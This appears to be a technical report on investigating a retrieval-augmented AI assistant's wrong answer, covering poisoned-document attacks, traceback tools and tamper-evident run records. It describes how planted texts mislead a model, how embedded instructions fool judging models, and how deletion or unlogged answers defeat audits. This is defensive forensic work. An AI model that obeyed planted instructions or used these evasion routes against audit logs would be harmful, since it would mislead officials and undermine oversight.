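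Suppose an independent notary signed the ministry's connection to the trade website, the hash went into a witnessed log at ten o'clock, and the stored text matches the hash. The inquiry can then be confident that the website gave the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent that morning. But these records can't show that the website was wrong and the duty was actually 5 per cent.

An attacker can produce such a page without breaking the cryptography. They can register a plausible domain name, get a genuine certificate for it and publish a false figure. They can also break into a respectable site and edit its page, and the site's own server will then send the false figure over a genuine connection. If the publisher's system signs articles automatically, it will sign the altered page too. Honest publishers also make mistakes or leave outdated tables online.

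The proof is still useful because it changes who has to answer for the figure. The ministry can show that it didn't invent the passage, and the website's owner can't deny having served it, although they may be able to show that an intruder put it there. The proof doesn't show whether the passage led the model to answer 15 per cent. The investigator has to look up the actual duty in the trading partner's official tariff. They could have that page notarised too, but they would believe its figure because the partner's government sets the duty.

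## Tracing a wrong answer to a planted document

An investigator who has looked up the official tariff knows that the duty on steel pipe was 5 per cent, not the 15 per cent the assistant gave. The next step is to find out which document, if any, led the model to that answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker can plant such a document without seeing the document store or the model. The search must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. The attacker can write a separate piece of text to meet each condition. In the steel-pipe case, the text could begin with the question itself, so that its vector is close to that of the official's question, and continue with a plausible paragraph that gives the duty as 15 per cent. In one test, the researchers added five such texts per question to a store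 of 2,681,468, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions.

The attacker could be anyone who can edit Wikipedia, run a website that the assistant searches, or add files to the ministry's own index. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. If three of the assistant's eight passages gave the true duty, the attacker would need to have planted at least four of the other five.

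### Removing passages one at a time

The simplest test is to remove one passage and run the model again. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for passage $c_i$:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid C, q) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $C$ is the set of eight passages and $y$ is the recorded answer. A high score for a passage means the answer becomes much less likely without it. The ministry would need eight reruns, one for each passage.

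This test can fail completely when an attacker plants more than one passage. Suppose passages 3 and 6 are both false. In one version, each gives the duty as 15 per cent, and either is enough to mislead the model. In another, passage 3 puts steel pipe in tariff class B, passage 6 gives the duty for class B as 15 per cent, and it takes both to mislead the model.

| Passages given to the model | Answer if either is enough | Answer if it needs both |
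|---|---|---|
| All eight | 15 | 15 |
| All except 3 | 15 | 5 |
| All except 6 | 15 | 5 |
| All except 3 and 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Only 3 | 15 | No figure |
| Only 6 | 15 | No figure |

When either passage is enough to produce the wrong answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the test misses both. Giving the model one passage at a time would identify them, but that test fails when the model needs both. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tests on questions with 50 retrieved passages, where an attacker had planted five texts and each was generally enough by itself. Removing one passage at a time found 24 per cent of the planted texts, and testing each passage alone found 87 per cent.

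An investigator can cover both cases by running the model on every subset of the passages. Eight passages have $2^8 = 256$ subsets, including the empty one. At five seconds a run, that takes about 21 minutes, which is acceptable for one disputed briefing. Fifty passages have about $10^{15}$ subsets, which is too many to run.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, condenses the results for all the subsets into one score per passage:

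$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{c_i\}) - v(R)\bigr]$$

In the steel-pipe case, $n$ is 8, and $v(R)$ is 1 if the model answers 15 after reading the passages in $R$ and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the average change a passage makes to $v$ when the passages are added in random order. If either false passage is enough to cause the error, passage 3 changes the answer only when it comes before passage 6. If the model needs both, passage 3 changes the answer only when it comes after passage 6. Each happens in half of the orders, so passage 3 scores ½ in both cases. The other six passages score zero. The Shapley value therefore identifies both false passages, but the investigator has to look at the subsets to see whether removing one would have prevented the error.

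TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages, discarding the weakest groups and splitting the rest. In the 50-passage test, it found 89 per cent of the planted texts, only two percentage points more than testing each passage alone, but took about 80 times as long. The extra time is mainly worthwhile when the model may have combined several passages. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to estimate all the one-at-a-time scores together, but faster scores would still miss two passages when either one is enough to produce the wrong answer.

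If the model still answers 15 in the run with no passages, it may have learned the false figure in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a rule for deciding whether an answer came from the passages or from training. The rule sets negative scores to zero and treats a passage as a source if it has at least an equal share of the total, which is 12.5 per cent for eight passages. The rule could mislead an inquiry because it ignores the absolute size of the scores. If passages 3 and 6 both score zero because either alone is enough to produce the answer, an irrelevant passage with a tiny positive score could make up the entire total and be treated as a source.

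Like replay, these tests need a model that the investigator can rerun under the original conditions. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial services typically don't provide the probabilities in the formula. A department that uses such a service can still compare the wording of the answers, but it should repeat each run several times because the figure might change by chance.

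### RAGForensics: searching the store again

Removal tests cover only the eight passages that the model read, and the attacker may have planted more. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which looks for any others, starting from a question and an answer that a user has reported as wrong.

1. The software searches the store with the original question and takes the top passages, as many as the assistant normally retrieves.
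2. A language model reads each one and judges whether it encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The software sets aside the passages that do and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found a full set of passages that the model considers harmless.

Suppose somebody planted twelve texts about steel pipe that rank above everything else. The first search returns eight of them. The second returns the other four and four genuine passages, and the third returns the same four genuine passages and four more. After 24 judgements, the investigator has found all twelve planted texts, including four that the assistant never read.

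The researchers tested RAGForensics on three standard sets of questions. Natural Questions contains Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, MS MARCO contains Bing searches with web pages, and HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. They used two versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that plants instructions to give the false answer. For each attack on each set, they collected 50 wrong answers, with five planted texts per question. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, both answered the questions and judged the passages. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4 per cent of texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the honest ones. At a 2.7 per cent rate, an investigator using it to check eight honest passages would wrongly flag at least one about a fifth of the time.

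An attacker who knows about RAGForensics can try to fool the judging model, for instance by adding a sentence claiming that the text leads to the correct answer. With tricks of this kind, the share of missed texts rose to at most 4.7 per cent. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included most of the same researchers, reports attacks that worked much better. Under one called Phantom, which makes the assistant refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 79 per cent of the planted texts on Natural Questions and 87 per cent on HotpotQA. The researchers blame instructions inside the planted texts, which misled the judging model as well as the assistant.

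Their replacement, RAGOrigin, scores each text instead of relying on a model's verdict. The score depends on how similar the text is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how likely the wrong answer becomes when a model reads that text alone. RAGOrigin then splits the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and treats the high-scoring group as planted. In the main tests, it missed less than 1 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the others. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of one-at-a-time removal, missed between 33 and 52 per cent of the planted texts on Natural Questions. But because RAGOrigin always makes two groups, it would flag some texts even if nobody had planted anything, so the ministry would first need other evidence of an attack.

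In RAGForensics, the operator checks for this by removing the suspicious texts and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that poisoning did not cause it. Here too, investigators should ask the question several times.

### RAGCharacter: finding the altered words

Sometimes an attacker alters only a small part of a passage. If the attacker changed one 60-character sentence on a 2,000-character page about tariffs and an investigator flagged the whole page, 97 per cent of the flagged text would be unaltered. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which is meant to find the altered sentence.

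During normal operation, the software records the ranked search results, the exact passages that reached the model, where each passage begins and ends in the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. When someone reports a wrong answer, the software masks parts of the prompt and reruns the model to see whether the answer changes. It first masks the text of the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the error persists, it masks up to five whole passages, one at a time. In the passage that affects the answer most, it then tries masking up to five sentences and up to twelve shorter phrases. Finally, it halves the phrase with the greatest effect up to six times. If the wrong answer persists, it repeats the process for up to three rounds.

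Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on Natural Questions and MS MARCO with five attacks and six models. The table gives the range of averages across the attacks. An overlap score of 1 means the software marked exactly the planted words.

| Measure | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the planted words (F1 score) | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.96 |
| Share of marked characters that were innocent | 0.3% to 13% | 0% to 23% |

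RAGForensics does far worse by this measure, but it was not designed to mark individual words. Cui and Liu adapted it to do so and tested it on four open-weight models. On Natural Questions, between 29 and 71 per cent of the characters it marked were false positives.

These figures cover only answers that matched a planted claim. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than 93 per cent of the questions on Natural Questions and followed a planted claim in only 3 to 6 per cent, so its results are based on few cases. At the other extreme, Google's small open-weight model Gemma followed a planted claim in 86 to 95 per cent of cases, but on MS MARCO between 29 and 48 per cent of its answers matched none.

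RAGCharacter also has an advantage in these tests because it starts by looking for the words of the wrong answer. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may make attacks easier to trace when they state the false answer plainly. A planted page could describe the duty as "three times the old rate of 5 per cent" without giving the figure 15. The software would then have to rely on its slower masking steps.

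Cui and Liu make the good objection to RAGForensics that a passage can support a wrong answer without having caused it. If the assistant retrieved two pages that gave the duty as 15 per cent, the model might have relied on only one of them. Masking text and rerunning the model gives better evidence of cause but, like any removal test, it can fail when either page alone is enough to produce the answer, because masking one leaves the other. RAGCharacter partly deals with this by keeping the first suspicious words masked while it looks for more.

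### The token-influence method: starting without a wrong answer

A successful attack may go unnoticed, so that nobody ever reports a wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look instead for a word or figure that strongly influences the model in several passages at once. For each token in a passage, they calculate

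$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model and $y$ is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient, $\nabla$, measures how much the probability of that phrase would change if those numbers changed slightly.

The method takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. With balanced settings, it keeps any resulting word or phrase that appears in at least four passages. It then repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:" and raises an alarm if the same token is highly influential in at least three passages. In the steel-pipe case, the flagged token would ideally be "15".

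Chen and colleagues tested this on the same three sets of questions with six small open-weight models, using only the PoisonedRAG attack. Their most sensitive settings detected over 90 per cent of attacks for nearly every model. The balanced settings gave these results in further tests:

| Passages retrieved | Planted passages in an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
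| 5 | 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |

False alarms rise with larger sets because the thresholds are fixed numbers of passages, and more passages give a word more chances to recur by coincidence. The ministry retrieves eight passages, so it would have to find its own thresholds. Even with a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent, it would get about 53 false alarms a day from 400 answers. If one answer a day were poisoned, only about one alarm in 60 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for first screening, with a further check on every alarm.

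The method also cannot distinguish agreement among honest passages from agreement among planted ones. On 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. Several accurate tariff pages that give the duty as 5 per cent could trigger an alarm, just as several false pages that give it as 15 per cent could.

An inquiry would mainly use the software to find other briefings that an attacker might have affected. The software takes about 10 seconds per question with ten passages, so it could check a full day of the ministry's answers in a little over an hour.

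### What each method needs on record

| Needed | RAGForensics | RAGCharacter | Token-influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrieved passages | No, it searches again | Yes, in rank order and exactly as the model received them | Yes, in any order |
| Snapshot of the store | Yes, with the same search software | No | No |
| Access to the model | Can send it questions | Can send it questions | Has its weights |
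| Result | Suspicious texts anywhere in the store | Suspicious words in the passages | An alarm and a possible target answer |

A department like DBT, which used Claude as a remote service for Redbox, could run RAGForensics or RAGCharacter but not the token-influence method. None of the three methods requires the investigator to know the correct answer, but RAGForensics and RAGCharacter can start only after somebody notices that an answer is wrong.

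### When the attacker deletes the text

Suppose the attacker deletes all the planted texts the day after the steel-pipe briefing, and the inquiry opens six weeks later. RAGForensics searches the current store and finds nothing suspicious. A rerun of the question gives 5 per cent. The original answer now looks like a random error by the model, and the inquiry cannot recover the planted texts because nobody kept copies.

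If the run record contains the eight passages in full, an investigator can still use removal tests and RAGCharacter. But it doesn't contain any planted texts that ranked ninth or lower. *Who Taught the Lie?* cites such texts as a reason to search beyond the retrieved passages, because any that remain in the store can produce the same wrong answer later. To find out whether the store held other planted texts on the day of the briefing, the investigator needs a snapshot from that day.

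Snapshots can be small if the ministry saves only what changes. Say its index holds 500,000 chunks of 2 kilobytes, or 1 gigabyte of text. A full copy every day would take up 365 gigabytes a year. If 1 per cent of the chunks change each day, the new versions take up 10 megabytes a day, or about 3.7 gigabytes a year. The software would keep each old chunk and mark when it was withdrawn, so an investigator could rebuild the index as it was at ten o'clock. The ministry should also keep the vectors or the exact embedding model.

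If only the ministry holds a snapshot, critics can object that the ministry could have edited it. The ministry can answer this by building a Merkle tree over the chunks and putting the root in its witnessed log every hour. Full copies made on the hour would miss a text that an attacker planted at 10:10 and deleted at 10:50, but an index that recorded every addition and withdrawal would keep a trace of it.

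Nobody can snapshot the whole web, so for live pages the investigator has only the copies the ministry saved as the pages arrived. The ministry should keep the list of search results with those copies.

The ministry's own staff could also destroy the evidence by accident. The researchers designed RAGForensics partly to remove planted texts from a store, and staff who find a false tariff will want to delete it at once. They should remove the text from the live index but keep it in the snapshot, and run any traceback on a copy.

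### Influence without intent

Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to the sauce when a user asked about cheese not sticking to pizza. The suggestion came from a joke in a Reddit comment. Wang and colleagues used this incident as a test case for TracLLM, which identified the comment. The comment caused the answer, but whoever wrote it was presumably trying to amuse people on Reddit, not to mislead Google's model.

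The same could be true of the steel-pipe passage. An old tariff page that was accurate in 2019 could get the same removal score as a forged one, and RAGForensics would flag both because its judging model does not check whether a text is true. Words such as "planted" and "poisoned" come from the experiments, where the researchers planted the texts themselves and so knew which they were. In a real inquiry, the software shows only that a passage probably influenced the answer.

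The text may contain clues to intent. A page that begins with the official's exact question looks suspicious, although FAQ pages do this too. Stronger signs would be five apparently unrelated websites publishing the same false duty in the same week, or a page containing hidden instructions to AI systems. RAGCharacter could show which words to compare with earlier copies of the page. If only the figure had changed since the previous week, the error could not be explained by the page being out of date.

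Finding the planted document does not establish who wrote or planted it. If the passage came from the ministry's index, the record of additions shows which account added it, but somebody else may have been using that account. The person who uploaded the file may also have received it from an outsider and believed it. If the passage came from a web page, a proof of origin identifies only the site, whose operators may themselves be victims. To identify the person responsible, an investigator will need login records, the website's own logs and interviews.

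## Signed records of whole AI runs: TRACE and rival designs

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. Outsiders had to rely on xAI's statement for the time of the change, the new wording and the lack of approval.

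xAI then published Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. Readers can compare one published version with the next, but they can't check which text the servers actually use.

According to xAI, nobody had changed the model. A log of only the model's name and the hash of its weights would therefore have shown the same values before and after the instructions changed. If each run record had also included a hash of the instructions, that hash would have changed with the first affected answer. Anyone with the records could then have dated the change and checked the published text against them. The ministry would have the same problem if somebody told its briefing assistant to prefer the newest passage regardless of its source.

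### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for signed records of what an AI agent did, and it has more industry backing than its rivals. OPAQUE, a company that sells software for running programs in trusted execution environments, introduced it in June 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in August. The Linux Foundation (2026) credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi with developing it, but TII (2026) names OPAQUE as the originator and Microsoft as a supporter. CoSAI, the industry group that recommends signing models, hosts the technical work.

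The TRACE package had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems can download the same package many times a day, so this figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use it.

The project page for *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. These are its main fields:

| Field | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| Subject | An identifier for the agent |
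| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a version number and a hash of its weights |
| Runtime | The type of processor (AMD) and the measurement of the software |
| Policy | A hash of the rules on tool calls, and whether the software enforces them |
| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the list of tool calls, and their number (three) |
| Build provenance | Where the software came from, and its hash |
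| Appraisal | The verdict of a party that checked the hardware evidence |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log |
| Key | The public key that belongs to the record's signer |

The sample has no field for standing instructions or for the text of an answer. Its policy field covers which tools the agent may use. For the ministry's assistant, a rule might allow searches of the tariff index and forbid sending email. A change like the one to Grok could leave every value in such a record the same.

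### How the hardware vouches for a session

The reference software for TRACE is a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. The descriptions in *cMCP* and in AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a later version of the same project's documentation, give this sequence:

1. As the gateway starts, it hashes its own code, its rules and its settings. The processor includes the result in a signed attestation.
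2. The gateway holds a signing key that never leaves the trusted execution environment. The matching public key goes into the record.
3. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of it, and adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record containing the attestation details and the last hash of the chain.

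The signature connects the session to the attested software, because only that software can use the key. An administrator who kept the first key of a sealed log could rewrite everything, but with the TRACE gateway, the ministry's administrators would first have to defeat the hardware. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) acknowledges that someone with physical access may be able to defeat it, and cites the TEE.fail attack. The admission carries some weight because Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

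An investigator should check three settings before relying on a record. If the gateway runs without special hardware, its records have a signature but no attestation. In "silent" mode, it neither blocks calls nor logs its decisions. By default, it signs one record per session, but the operator can choose one per call. The ministry would do better with one per call, since a single session might run all morning.

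The record covers only part of the run. Siddique writes that it currently covers which tools the agent called, what the gateway decided about each call and which rules it had loaded. The tool's own server is outside the protected environment. Each entry in the transcript gives the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. From the ten o'clock record, an inquiry could learn that the assistant had run a search and that the gateway had allowed it, but not that one of the retrieved pages gave the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent.

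### The standards TRACE combines

TRACE takes most of its parts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. One published standard, Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), defines the roles. An attester, such as the ministry's server, produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party, such as an inquiry, uses the verdict. Another published standard, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), provides a format for claims of this kind.

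The log comes from SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of Certificate Transparency from website certificates to signed statements about almost anything. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its acceptance rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The rules have to be in the log too, so an auditor can see what the service was accepting on a given day.

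A statement can be a hash, which would let the ministry keep its briefings confidential. The ministry should probably also register the same statement with several services. If somebody steals a service's signing key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and start again with a new key. A second service's receipt would still cover any entry lost in the rollback.

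SCITT's architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the document that defines how software communicates with a transparency service was in final editing in late November. The same page lists 39 related documents, and 15 of their titles mention agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so most of these may never be adopted. For now, though, an inquiry that collects records from several suppliers could receive them in several incompatible formats.

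TRACE has a public registry for its records, but in July 2026 Siddique said the work of anchoring each record there was still under way. Without that anchoring, an inquiry can check the record it receives but can't tell whether the operator signed others.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a separate draft, describes a format that seems closer to what the ministry needs. It covers the messages themselves, along with tool calls, reasoning traces and system events.

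### VAP and the promise of complete records

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) makes a stronger promise than TRACE. It aims to make audit trails for automated decisions "provably complete", so that an auditor can establish that nothing is missing. The draft combines inclusion proofs, consistency proofs, numbered records and regular publication of the log's root outside the operator's control, and specifies no new cryptography.

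These methods prove that nobody removed an entry after it was logged. If the ministry's software logs the steel-pipe answer as number 81 and somebody later deletes it, the next consistency proof fails. But if the software never logs that answer and gives the number 81 to the next one, the numbering has no gap and every proof succeeds. The methods therefore guarantee only that the log keeps every entry it receives, which is less than Kamimura promises.

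Publishing the roots elsewhere protects better, because it would expose the ministry and the log's operator if they worked together to rebuild the whole log. VAP is one person's proposal so far, and the current draft expires on 22 January 2027. It leaves the format of the records to later documents for each field, such as one by Kamimura on algorithmic trading.

### VCT and answers that users regenerate

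Officials don't always accept the assistant's first answer. In one version of the steel-pipe story, the assistant correctly answers 5 per cent, but the official presses "regenerate", gets 15 per cent and copies that into the briefing. A record of the final conversation would leave out the first answer.

*VCT* records each question and its answer as one link in a hash chain. Regenerating an answer starts a second branch from the same point and leaves the first in place. The last hashes of all the branches go into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the roots of all the user's conversations go into another tree for the account. The user and the server sign the account's root. When a user deletes a conversation, the software replaces its root with a marker that still commits to the earlier state, so the deletion is visible.

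The second signature mainly protects the official. If the ministry later changed 15 to 5 in its records to blame the official for the briefing, it would need a new signature from the official's key. The second signature is less useful to an outside inquiry, because the official and the server both belong to the ministry and could sign a false version together. The user's devices also exchange signed roots directly, which exposes a server that shows the laptop and the phone different histories.

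Courts already use such conversations. *VCT* cites an American criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit quoted the defendant's questions to ChatGPT. The evidence in cases like this depends on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody altered the platform's logs. Tamper-evident records would add little computing time or data. In the prototype, each cryptographic operation took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and the extra data came to about 190 bytes, or 0.9 per cent of a 21-kilobyte text.

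### Anchoring a log on a blockchain

Agent Flight Recorder, a design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, records each action of an agent in eight parts: what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent consulted, which software versions it used, and which other agent requested the action. It stores the sources with hashes of their content, which TRACE's transcript entries don't include. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

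The recorder groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree over each. It then computes a value from the tree's root and the previous batch's value, and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. The published data contains no event content.

The researchers changed, deleted or reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, as the ministry's chain would, but the trees detected every change. Only the published values revealed a second version of the log that had its own consistent history.

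The median delay was 48 microseconds per event, but the delay rose to about 30 milliseconds in the slowest 1 per cent of cases, when the software was closing a batch and preparing to publish. An event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. For the ministry's 3,600 daily events, that is less than 2 megabytes.

Publishing costs depend heavily on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the work involved in 100 test transactions and calculated the price on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. At their prices, the ministry would pay:

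| How often the ministry publishes | Longest unprotected stretch of the working day | Ethereum, per year | Rollup, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 10 hours | $2,513 | $0.84 |
| Every hour | 1 hour | $25,130 | $8.38 |
| Every 100 events | 17 minutes | $90,469 | $30.16 |

Fees on both networks vary a lot, so these figures are rough. Many rollups also depend on a single operator to order transactions, and if that operator goes down, the unprotected stretch gets longer.

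Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the two sides of a dispute to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This would matter if the ministry's trading partner wanted to check what the assistant had told the minister, because the partner might not accept British witnesses. But the partner would still need to know which blockchain entries belonged to the ministry, so the ministry would have to announce its identity outside the blockchain, for example in a signed notice. Without that announcement, the ministry could publish two logs under two identities and later produce whichever suited it.

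The comparison with other methods also rests on argument, because the researchers did not test their system against a log with witnesses or a timestamping service. They accept that either may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, as they would have in most inquiries into a ministry whose log has independent witnesses. The ministry could still add a daily entry on a rollup, for under a dollar a year, in case its witnesses shut down.

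### A run record for the ministry

None of these designs records everything an inquiry into the steel-pipe briefing would need, but the ministry could combine parts of them. Here is a record for the ten o'clock answer, assuming the ministry runs its own copy of an open-weight model. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Field | Entry | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
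| Number and time | 81 on 10 February, 10:00:00 | The official's receipt |
| Question | Duty on imported steel pipe | The official |
| Model weights | e6a3 | Signed records of each change since the developer's release |
| Software and settings | Version, temperature, seed | The outside party that set the day's starting value |
| Standing instructions | b3d0, in force since 2 February | Signatures of the two people who approved them |
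| Document index | Root at 10:00, embedding model 18fa | Witnesses to the hourly roots |
| Retrieved passages | Eight, in rank order, with text, source and hash | A notary, for passages from the web |
| Full text given to the model | 6e91 | An auditor who rebuilds it from the parts above |
| Answer | 15 per cent | The official, and a replay |
| Attestation | c27d | The processor's maker |
| Previous record | 7c1e | Anyone who holds that record's receipt |

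The gateway signs the record, and the ministry registers its hash. A receipt comes back a moment later and is stored with the record. It contains the record's position in the log and the witnesses' signatures.

The TRACE gateway can't fill in this table from its current position. It stands between the agent and its tools, so the instructions and the answer never pass through it. If the ministry also put a gateway between the assistant and the model, the full text of the instructions and the answer would pass through that one. The hash b3d0 would then be computed from the instructions the model received, and a change like the one at xAI would show up in the next record.

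Two signatures on the instructions would also help settle who approved a change, since a name typed into a log by somebody else proves very little. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly recommend that when an action needs human approval, the approver's signature should cover that particular action.

### An answer that nobody logged

The hardest problem for any of these records is an event that was never recorded. Khare, writing about a recorder called AgentTrace, notes that each capture method covers only part of a session, and that a record nobody has altered can still be missing events.

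A counter helps if the software assigns the number early enough. The gateway could assign number 81 as soon as the official submits the question, before anyone knows the answer, and the briefing screen could display it. If somebody later suppresses the answer, the log jumps from 80 to 82. To close the gap, they would have to renumber the day's remaining 319 answers, and the officials who asked those questions would hold receipts with the old numbers. The count of three tool calls in TRACE's sample gives weaker protection, because a fourth call that bypassed the gateway would not change it.

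Outside records, such as a supplier's bills, provide a second count of runs. If the ministry used a remote model and the supplier billed it for 400 requests on a day with 399 run records, one answer would be missing from the records. The bill wouldn't show which one, but it would justify asking the supplier for its logs.

An auditor could also submit secret test questions and later ask for proof that they are in the log. If the ministry failed to log a random 5 per cent of its answers, the probability that 60 test questions would expose this is

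$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

This can detect records lost through faulty software or careless staff, but not the deliberate removal of only the steel-pipe answer, because none of the auditor's questions would be missing.

A gateway makes it harder to omit records because it blocks anything it has not checked. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that writes each tool request in a fixed format, checks it against rules and signs it if it passes. The gateway then verifies the signature before the tool runs and logs the requests it accepts. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, even on small devices, and the system rejected more than 98.7 per cent of expired, malformed, repeated or forbidden requests. The design is meant to stop outside attackers and does not cover insiders, who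 are the main suspects when an answer is missing from the ministry's log.

To guard against insiders, the ministry could configure the model's server to answer only requests signed by an attested gateway. Administrators could still undo this unless the server itself was attested. AgenTrust also has an experimental sandbox, a closed environment for running the agent, and tests that check for ways to bypass it.

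Large systems run several copies of a gateway. Since July 2026, MCP has allowed any copy to handle any request, and Siddique points out that no single component now has a view of the whole interaction. If the ministry ran three copies and gave an inquiry the logs of only two, both logs would pass every check. The ministry should therefore register each copy's public key in the witnessed log on the day that copy starts, so that the inquiry knows how many logs to ask for.

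None of this covers advice from outside the pipeline, such as an answer on an official's personal phone. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties not to accept a signed statement if they can't find its receipt, but that doesn't help with AI advice that nobody declares. Even inside the pipeline, if the official and the administrators both wanted the ten o'clock answer gone, the official could also destroy the receipt. The gap in the numbers would remain, but nothing would show what had been there.

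### An entry that was false when somebody made it

TRACE's sample record contains a small example of the opposite problem. Its issue time, stored as seconds since the start of 1970, is 10:55 on 23 June 2025, while the link to its log entry gives 09:15 on 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake made in preparing the sample, but a gateway with a wrong clock would sign such a record, a log would accept it, and both signatures would be valid. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it.

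An outside log can expose this mistake because it adds its own time to the receipt, but it can't expose a wrong entry in the model field. The sample gives a hash for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic does not publish, so a customer that calls the model remotely can't compute the hash and would have to copy whatever the supplier provided. If the supplier had switched to a cheaper model but still provided the Sonnet hash, the record would preserve the wrong hash.

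Investigators should therefore ask how each value got into the record. The software can compute some values from the run, for instance by hashing the weights as it loads them or the text as it passes through the gateway. It copies others from a settings file or a supplier's message. Attestation makes computed values much more reliable because it identifies the program that computed them, but it doesn't help if a copied value was wrong at the source. The ministry could mark every field as computed or copied, which would add a few bytes to each record and might shorten an inquiry by weeks.

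Even a computed value depends on the program, since an approved gateway that always wrote e6a3 in the model field would still pass attestation.

When the ministry discovers a false entry, it should leave the entry in the log and register a correction. SCITT allows an issuer to make a new statement about the same subject, which can replace the first without erasing it. An inquiry should ask for both statements, since the times on their receipts show how long the false entry stood uncorrected.

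## A worked inquiry into one suspect briefing

In this hypothetical inquiry, it is April 2027, fourteen months after the ministry's assistant gave the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent. The minister used that figure in a negotiation on 10 February 2026 and made a concession to get the duty cut to 5 per cent, which was already the true rate. In this version, a supplier hosts the approved open-weight model on its own server, and the ministry runs the rest of the assistant. The inquiry has three suspects:

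- The supplier could have saved money by running a 4-bit copy of the model.
- An administrator at the ministry could have changed the standing instructions before the briefing, or the log after it.
- A contributor to a trade website could have edited the tariff page that the answer cited. The page now gives 5 per cent.

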